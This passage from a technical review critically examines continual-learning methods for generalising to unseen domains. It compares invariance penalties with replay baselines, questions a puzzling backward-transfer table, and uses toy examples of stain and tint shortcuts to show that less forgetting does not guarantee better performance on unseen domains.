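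Three different methods score highest across the five conditions, and a developer must choose one before seeing the unseen domain. The average of all five full methods is therefore a better guide to what an uninformed choice would achieve. This average exceeds ER-ACE in every condition, by 0.7 to 2.9 points, which is evidence in favour of the full methods, but it exceeds the best replay baseline in only two conditions. The three datasets also leave out TinyImageNetC and WM811K, the two on which CL-CORAL trails ER-ACE.

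These repeats cast doubt on CL-CORAL's largest gain. Its score of 45.2 per cent on Covertype has a standard error of 3.9, so the three runs differed by many points. On the same unseen area, it scored 37.3 per cent with half the store, 37.5 with a quarter of the store, and 36.4 with half the updates. (The paper's tables for the smaller stores appear to swap the Covertype and CIFAR10C headings, and these figures correct for that.) The three replay baselines stayed between 37 and 39 per cent throughout. The higher score may require both a full store and full training, but one or two lucky runs would produce the same pattern. If CL-CORAL scored 37.5 per cent on Covertype, its overall average would be 63.4, and its lead over ER-ACE would shrink from 1.9 points to 0.6.

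Sensitivity to settings could explain such differences between runs. Janetzky and colleagues took the best run of each method, varied $\lambda$ and $\beta$, and found that scores often changed by less than two points. This is true of CL-VREX, but the plotted scores for CL-CORAL on Covertype range over tens of points, so a search with twenty trials could easily miss the good settings.

### The gap to pooled training

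As an upper reference, the study trains uniform risk minimisation (URM) on all training domains at once. Krishnamachari, Ng and Foo (2024) introduced URM in *Uniformly Distributed Feature Representations for Fair and Robust Learning*. They argue on theoretical grounds that a model is more robust to changes in the data if its features are evenly distributed, so URM trains the network to spread its features evenly in the final layer. This distinguishes it from plain ERM, and unlike the invariance penalties tested here, it does not need domain labels.

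URM has no score on Covertype. On the other five datasets, the averages are:

| Method | Average over five datasets |
|---|---|
| Sequential fine-tuning | 58.8 |
| ER-ACE | 67.8 |
| CL-CORAL | 68.6 |
| URM, all domains together | 73.6 |

The paper reports an average of 73.3 for URM, slightly below the average of its individual scores. Comparing that figure with CL-CORAL's 64.7 would exaggerate the gap, because only CL-CORAL's average includes the difficult Covertype data. On the shared datasets, CL-CORAL is five points behind URM and less than one point ahead of ER-ACE. The gap with URM is 8.5 points on RotatedMNIST but only 1.4 on Camelyon17, where five thousand stored patches seem nearly as useful as access to all four hospitals.

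Janetzky and colleagues did not train ERM on the pooled data, so their study does not show whether a sequential invariance method does better or worse than ordinary training on all the data. The five-point gap combines the effect of receiving domains one at a time with any gain from using URM instead of ERM. Krishnamachari and colleagues report that URM generalises better than ERM, which would put pooled ERM below 73.6, but their experiments do not show how far below on these datasets. Janetzky and colleagues also did not train CORAL or V-REx on the pooled data, so their results do not show how much of the original penalties' effect remains when only a small store of old examples is kept.

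### How strong the case for invariance is

Janetzky and colleagues read their results more favourably. Their methods take the top three places by average among all the sequential methods they tested. CL-CORAL also has the best average rank, 2.8 out of 18, compared with 5.2 for ER-ACE, so its success does not depend only on large differences in one or two datasets. The comparison of naive and full methods also shows convincingly that old examples make a large difference to these penalties, as one would expect if a penalty has to be computed for the same model in several domains.

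They also attribute the gain to causal mechanisms. They argue that nearly all methods perform well enough in the training domains, so better results in the unseen domain must come from learning the causes of the label. This does not follow, because better memory of old domains, more replay or a regularising effect of the extra terms could produce the same result. In plots of the feature space, the training and unseen domains overlap closely under CL-CORAL, but a model that has learned a shortcut can also produce this overlap, as the colour problem shows. A direct test would add a shortcut to the training stream and reverse its relation to the label in the unseen domain.

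The study also compares its methods with three that adapt to the unseen domain using unlabelled examples from it. TENT, which makes a model's predictions on new data more confident, has the highest average of the three, at 53.6. CL-CORAL averages 11 points more than TENT without using any such examples. ER-ACE beats TENT by nine points, so again most of CL-CORAL's lead does not require an invariance penalty. Adaptation can still help a lot on individual datasets. TENT scored 36.8 per cent on Covertype, close to ER-ACE, and 91.4 per cent on Camelyon17, close to CL-CORAL.

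In their abstract, Janetzky and colleagues describe the study as, to their knowledge, the first to develop domain-invariant representation methods for continual learning. This set of penalties was new, but the general idea was not. Alesiani and colleagues had already tried IRM on a sequence of domains, and *A Unified Approach to Domain Incremental Learning with Memory* (2023) had combined invariance with replay. Its method, UDIL, is essentially DANN with a replay store, and it also adjusts the weights of its different replay terms during training. UDIL would have been a natural baseline for the new methods, but the study did not include it.

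No independent group seems to have published a replication as of early December 2026. The closest later study, *Near-Zero Forgetting Is Not Enough* (Ruiz, Tuytelaars and colleagues, 2026), tests a robot model with replay under changed conditions but does not include an invariance penalty. The evidence that adding a penalty to replay helps therefore still comes from one group, with three runs per method.

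## Whether less forgetting means better performance on unseen domains

Reducing forgetting may help a model generalise, but it doesn't guarantee better performance on unseen domains. Replay, which researchers developed to reduce forgetting, produced most of the improvement on unseen domains in Janetzky and colleagues' experiments. However, a model can remember its training hospitals in ways that are useless at hospital E, and backward transfer doesn't include performance at E.

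Suppose a tumour classifier trains at hospital A and then at hospital B, and half of the patches at every hospital contain tumour. Judging by cell shape is right 80 per cent of the time everywhere. At A, reading a blue tint as tumour is right 95 per cent of the time. At B the link reverses, so reading blue as healthy is right 95 per cent of the time. At E, tint and diagnosis are unrelated. After training at A, the model follows the tint and scores 95 per cent there. Training at B can then leave it with any of these rules:

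| Rule after training at B | Accuracy at A | Accuracy at B | Backward transfer | Accuracy at E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tint, always read as at B | 5% | 95% | −90 | 50% |
| Shape | 80% | 80% | −15 | 80% |
| Tint, read differently at each hospital | 95% | 95% | 0 | 50% |

Plain fine-tuning tends to produce a model that interprets tint in every image the way it would at B. Replay puts images from A and B in the same update, and across both hospitals tint indicates the right answer only half the time. A model that cannot tell the hospitals apart then has to rely on shape, so it forgets less than the fine-tuned model and also does better at E.

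If the model can identify the hospital from the scanner, however, it can keep a separate tint rule for each one. It then forgets nothing, but its accuracy at E is no better than chance. It still scores higher on backward transfer than the model that uses shape, because giving up a shortcut lowers accuracy at A and the formula counts that drop as forgetting. V-REx adds no penalty either, since the model's losses at A and B are equal.

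### Accuracy in the training domains

Janetzky and colleagues report each model's accuracy in its training domains at the end of the sequence, measured on the training images. Across their 18 sequential methods, average accuracy in the training domains correlates with average accuracy in the unseen domain at about 0.7. This supports the simple explanation, but some of the correlation comes from methods that did badly everywhere. The six methods with the highest accuracy in the training domains show a different pattern.

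| Method | Training domains | Unseen domain |
|---|---|---|
| ER-ACE | 91.4 | 62.8 |
| STAR | 90.9 | 62.1 |
| FDR | 89.7 | 61.2 |
| CL-MMD | 89.5 | 63.1 |
| CL-VREX | 89.1 | 63.4 |
| CL-CORAL | 88.0 | 64.7 |

The three replay methods without an invariance penalty score highest in the training domains and lowest in the unseen one. This is only weak evidence that the penalty lowers accuracy in the training domains and raises it in the unseen one, because with three runs per method, gaps of one or two points in the last column could be due to chance.

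The differences on Covertype, the forest data, are much larger. ER-ACE scores 81.5 per cent in the training areas and 37.7 in the unseen one, while CL-CORAL scores 63.2 and 45.2. In later repeats CL-CORAL reached about 37 per cent in the unseen area, which would still roughly match ER-ACE, even though CL-CORAL is 18 points less accurate in the training areas. Fine-tuning is about as accurate as CL-CORAL in the training areas, at 64.3 per cent, but scores only 8.1 in the unseen one.

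Two methods can also be equally accurate in the training domains but differ widely in the unseen one. On RotatedMNIST, A-GEM and CoPE, which stores a typical feature vector for each class, both reach 97.7 per cent on the training rotations. At the unseen rotation of 75 degrees, A-GEM scores 54.8 per cent and CoPE 68.7 per cent. Training-domain and unseen-domain accuracy agree better on TinyImageNetC, where ER-ACE and CL-Fishr have the highest accuracy in the training domains and tie for the highest in the unseen one. With 200 classes, the main difficulty there is probably recognising the objects at all, so whatever helps in one domain helps in the others.

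None of these figures measures forgetting directly. CL-CORAL may score 63.2 per cent on the training areas because it forgot the early ones, or because its extra loss terms kept it from learning them well. Distinguishing these explanations requires comparing the final accuracy on each domain with the accuracy just after training on it.

### A backward-transfer table that is hard to read

Janetzky and colleagues report backward transfer and state the usual convention that negative numbers mean forgetting, but almost all their numbers are positive. Even sequential fine-tuning averages +11.3 points, compared with +10.7 for CL-CORAL, +9.5 for ER-ACE, and between +7.7 and +8.4 for the other four invariance methods.

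Taken literally, this means that later training raised fine-tuning's accuracy on earlier domains by 11.3 points, more than for any of the invariance methods. If so, less forgetting cannot explain why those methods do better than fine-tuning on unseen domains. The paper concludes that its methods retrospectively improve performance on earlier domains, but the same table shows a larger improvement for fine-tuning.

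A reversed sign, the obvious explanation, does not fit the other results. ER-ACE has a value of 10.3 on RotatedMNIST and a final accuracy of 99.1 per cent in the training domains. If 10.3 were a loss, its accuracy on the earlier rotations would have started at about 109 per cent. The same problem arises for 16 of the 18 methods on that dataset, provided both tables use comparable images. The table cannot contain absolute values either, because three of its entries are negative.

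The literal reading is plausible where training was short. On TinyImageNetC, 2,500 updates of at most 32 images amount to no more than one pass through the clean training images. A model may still be learning the 200 classes when the first domain ends, and continue learning them on later domains. This could explain fine-tuning's backward transfer of +25.5 on this dataset. The literal reading is harder to accept on RotatedMNIST. STAR finishes at 98.8 per cent with a backward transfer of +18.4, so its accuracy just after training on each earlier rotation must have averaged only about 80 per cent, which would be poor for handwritten digits after 1,000 updates.

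Alternatively, the "original performance" in the comparison may have been measured before training on each domain ended. The figures would then mostly measure how much a model learned. The paper does not specify when that measurement was taken.

Across the 18 methods, average backward transfer and average accuracy in the unseen domain are almost uncorrelated (about −0.1), and this result does not depend on the sign. On Covertype, EWC is an extreme case, with the highest backward transfer of any method (+21.8) but an accuracy of 8.0 per cent in the unseen area.

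### When each class comes from one domain

Continual learning with new classes provides clearer examples of models that remember well but generalise poorly. In *Domain Generalizable Continual Learning*, Yan, Sun and colleagues (2025) trained models on a sequence of tasks, each with new classes from a single domain, and then tested every class in every domain. One of their datasets, DigitsDG, contains the ten digits in four styles, including handwriting and photographed house numbers. Each of its five tasks teaches two digits in one style.

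RanPAC leaves a pretrained network largely unchanged and classifies images using stored statistics of its features. Its final accuracy on DigitsDG was 89.25 per cent when each digit appeared in the style it was learned in, and 1.44 per cent when it appeared in the other styles. Random guessing among ten digits would score 10 per cent, so the model's errors were systematic. It had probably learned to use style as a shortcut. If the model saw the digit 3 only in handwriting and 7 only in photographs, it may mistake a photographed 3 for a 7. S-Prompt, which learns a separate set of extra inputs for each task, shows the same pattern, with accuracies of 45.72 and 0.36 per cent.

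The data makes this failure likely, because style almost determines the digit in the training images. The problem is smaller when every hospital contributes both tumour and healthy patches. A model can also remember well without failing elsewhere. On CORe50, which shows 50 objects under 11 sets of conditions such as lighting and background, RanPAC scored 100 per cent in the conditions where it had learned each object and 52.3 per cent in the others. SLCA, which updates the whole network slowly, scored 98.9 and 80.5 per cent.

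In these tests, a domain that was new for one class had usually appeared in training with other classes. Yan and colleagues also tested on a domain that was new for every class. For CORe50, they trained the ten tasks in ten different conditions and used the eleventh only for testing. They measured forgetting as the highest accuracy a model reached on a task minus its final accuracy, so here a higher number means more forgetting. The table shows forgetting on the training domains and final accuracy in the eleventh condition.

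| Method | Forgetting, training domains | Accuracy, wholly unseen domain |
|---|---|---|
| HiDe | 4.0 | 36.7% |
| CODA-Prompt | 6.5 | 48.6% |
| DoT-L2P | 9.1 | 72.7% |
| L2P | 15.3 | 53.4% |
| RanPAC | 18.2 | 69.7% |

HiDe generalises worst despite forgetting least, and RanPAC comes close to the best score on unseen domains even though it forgets most. This is partly because a model with low accuracy has little accuracy to lose. HiDe finished at only 32 per cent in the training domains, so its fall of four points is not evidence that it retains what it learns well. Comparing methods by forgetting alone therefore favours methods that learned little in the first place.

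The paper introduces DoT, an addition to existing methods that uses information about domains instead of removing it. For each class, DoT stores the mean and spread of the network's final features. For each domain, it stores 16 samples of features from all layers, because the middle layers carry more information about the domain. A small attention module combines the two to produce artificial features, such as those of a 3 in a house-number photograph. The final classifier trains on these combinations, so it can no longer use style to identify the digit.

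Adding DoT to L2P reduced forgetting and raised accuracy in the unseen domain. On DigitsDG, where models were trained on three styles and tested on the fourth, adding DoT to SLCA raised accuracy in the unseen style from 45.1 to 54.8 per cent, while forgetting stayed at 20.4 points. The size of this gain is uncertain because SLCA's accuracy in the unseen style varied by 13.5 points between runs. Still, the result is consistent with the idea that stopping a model from relying on a shortcut can improve generalisation without reducing forgetting.

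### A forgotten class is lost in every domain

Forgetting still matters because a model that has forgotten a class cannot recognise it in any domain. Yan and colleagues measured how far accuracy fell from its peak in both the training domains and the wholly unseen CORe50 domain. For 9 of the 15 method versions they tested, the two falls differed by less than half a point. L2P, for example, lost 15.3 points in the training domains and 15.1 in the unseen one. So a method's forgetting is a fair guide to how much its accuracy in a new domain will fall as training continues, though it reveals little about how high that accuracy was.

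*Cross-Sample Relational Fusion* (Xie, Wang and colleagues, 2026) can be used to estimate how much of the benefit of memory carries over to unseen domains. The networks start without pretraining and learn new classes in stages. Every stage includes images from all the training domains, so forgetting concerns only classes. One domain is held out for testing. The next table compares the gain from adding replay to plain fine-tuning with the further gain from CORF, the paper's own method. Both gains are in percentage points, averaged over the stages.

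| Dataset | Replay, training domains | Replay, unseen domain | CORF, training domains | CORF, unseen domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office-Home, 13 stages | +31.1 | +16.4 | +1.8 | +1.9 |
| Office-Home, 5 stages | +19.0 | +9.6 | +3.3 | +2.6 |
| DomainNet, 5 stages | +7.3 | +3.2 | +2.8 | +4.9 |
| PACS, 3 stages | +12.0 | +3.4 | +4.7 | +9.3 |

Replay improves performance in the unseen domain in every case, but only by a quarter to a half as much as in the training domains. CORF's gains in the training domains are smaller than replay's, but they carry over better to the unseen domain. On DomainNet and PACS, CORF's gains are almost twice as large in the unseen domain as in the training domains.

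CORF blends pictures of the same class from different domains, mainly in the regions that contribute least to the prediction, so that backgrounds become less informative. It also counteracts forgetting by keeping the similarities between images close to those in the previous version of the network. When Xie and colleagues added it to FOSTER, another method for learning classes in stages, accuracy in the training domains of Office-Home stayed at 53.1 per cent over 13 stages, while accuracy in the unseen domain rose from 32.4 to 37.9 per cent. They used only one random seed, and scores differ widely depending on which domain they hide, so individual gains are less reliable than the overall pattern. The blending also needs pictures from several domains at once, which a developer who receives data from one hospital at a time does not have.

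### Whether remembering helps with the next domain

A developer may care more about how a model performs at the next hospital in a sequence than at an arbitrary new one. In the *Wild-Time* tests by Yao and colleagues, none of the three methods designed to reduce forgetting (EWC, SI and A-GEM) beat plain fine-tuning by more than one point on later years, except on hospital readmission. Staying accurate on the oldest years helps a model little when the future is most similar to recent years.

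*Dual-Stage Invariant Continual Learning under Extreme Visual Sparsity* (Zhang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between keeping a representation stable and keeping old skills. The researchers trained a network to detect satellites and debris in images taken in space, first on one stretch of images from a camera and then on the next. They call their method invariant because it keeps the updated network close to the previous one. The invariance is over time; the method does not compare domains with each other. The table reports mean average precision, which rises when the network finds more objects and raises fewer false alarms.

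| What training on the new domain keeps close to the old network | Old domain | New domain |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 34.3 | 36.2 |
| The detections | 37.8 | 36.8 |
| The internal features | 30.7 | 42.5 |
| Both | 44.2 | 41.0 |

Constraining only the internal features increased forgetting but improved performance on the new domain by six points. Forgetting may have increased because the part of the network that turns features into detections could still change. Constraining both parts worked much better on the old domain and nearly as well on the new one, so a model can sometimes do well on both. However, the network had trained on the new domain before this test, and the study did not test its continual methods on any unseen domain.

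### What fine-tuning can take from a pretrained model

Backward transfer also does not measure the forgetting of what a network learned in pretraining, before it was trained on hospital A. A pretrained network may already recognise a cell nucleus under many stains, including some that no training hospital uses. Fine-tuning can weaken its ability to recognise nuclei under those unused stains, and backward transfer does not change because no training domain contains them.

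A model with three weights shows how. The feature extractor responds to a nucleus with strength $b_1$ under a pink stain and $b_2$ under a blue one. After pretraining both are 1. The classifier multiplies the response by $v$, which starts at 0, and the correct output is 1 under either stain. Hospital A uses only the pink stain, so training minimises $\tfrac12(1-vb_1)^2$ and never changes $b_2$. For small steps, with learning rates $\eta_b$ for the extractor and $\eta_v$ for the classifier,

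$$b_1^2 = 1+\frac{\eta_b}{\eta_v}\,v^2 .$$

Training stops when $vb_1=1$. With equal learning rates, this happens at $v=0.786$ and $b_1=1.272$. The model's output is then correct at hospital A, but under the blue stain it is $vb_2=0.786$, which is 21 per cent too low. The extractor did part of the learning, but only for the pink stain, so the classifier's weight $v$ stopped short of 1. If the extractor stays frozen, $v$ rises to 1 and the output is correct under both stains. If the extractor learns at a thousandth of the classifier's rate, $v$ ends at 0.9995 and the output under the blue stain is only 0.05 per cent too low.

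In the experiments of Yan and colleagues, SLCA uses this ratio, with a learning rate of 0.01 for the classifier and 0.00001 for the pretrained network. The version that stores only the spread of each feature scored 78.1 per cent in the unseen CORe50 domain, while L2P, which freezes the network and learns only small extra inputs, scored 53.4 per cent. Freezing a network therefore does not guarantee better generalisation. However, much of SLCA's lead comes from correcting its classifier with stored statistics of earlier classes. The comparable version of DoT gives L2P a similar correction and raises its score to 69.0 per cent.

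Yan and colleagues write that updating all the weights often leads to severe forgetting of pretrained knowledge, but they did not test fine-tuning at an ordinary learning rate, which would have measured how much the model forgot. Son and colleagues came closer to measuring this. Their altered version of CLIP lost accuracy on other datasets when they trained it on ImageNet alone, and gained accuracy when they added general captioned images. The captioned images work rather like replay of pretraining data. A store of patches from hospitals A to D would not serve this purpose, because it contains only images the model saw after pretraining.

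### Learning from the new domain without labels

A model can also forget while it adapts to the domain on which it will be tested. Janetzky and colleagues tested three adaptation methods, and two did worse on average than sequential fine-tuning, which used no examples from the unseen domain. Fine-tuning averaged 50.4 per cent, CoTTA 49.5 and SHOT++ 36.2. On CIFAR10C, SHOT++ scored 19.1 per cent and fine-tuning 66.3. Even TENT, the third method, did worse than fine-tuning on RotatedMNIST, scoring 28.0 per cent against 39.5. These methods learn from the model's own predictions, so when many predictions are wrong, the updates can reinforce the errors and erase what the model had learned about the task.

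*TestDG* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) aims to make such updates useful beyond the current domain. The method keeps a small set of vectors that describe the previous test domain. One part of the model learns to separate these vectors from those of the current domain, and the encoder then learns to make the two sets alike. Because the encoder keeps changing, the method also updates the stored vectors so that their distance from the current ones stays the same. This update addresses the problem that made the naive stored summaries unreliable in the sequential experiments.

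Lee and colleagues used TestDG to adapt a model to ten test domains in turn, then tested it on five unseen domains. They report that it generalised better than models adapted with earlier test-time methods. TestDG stores vectors from only one earlier domain, so the gain does not seem to require storing vectors from many. But the model also trains on its own predicted labels and sees many more domains than a model trained at four hospitals, so the result does not isolate the effect of invariance.
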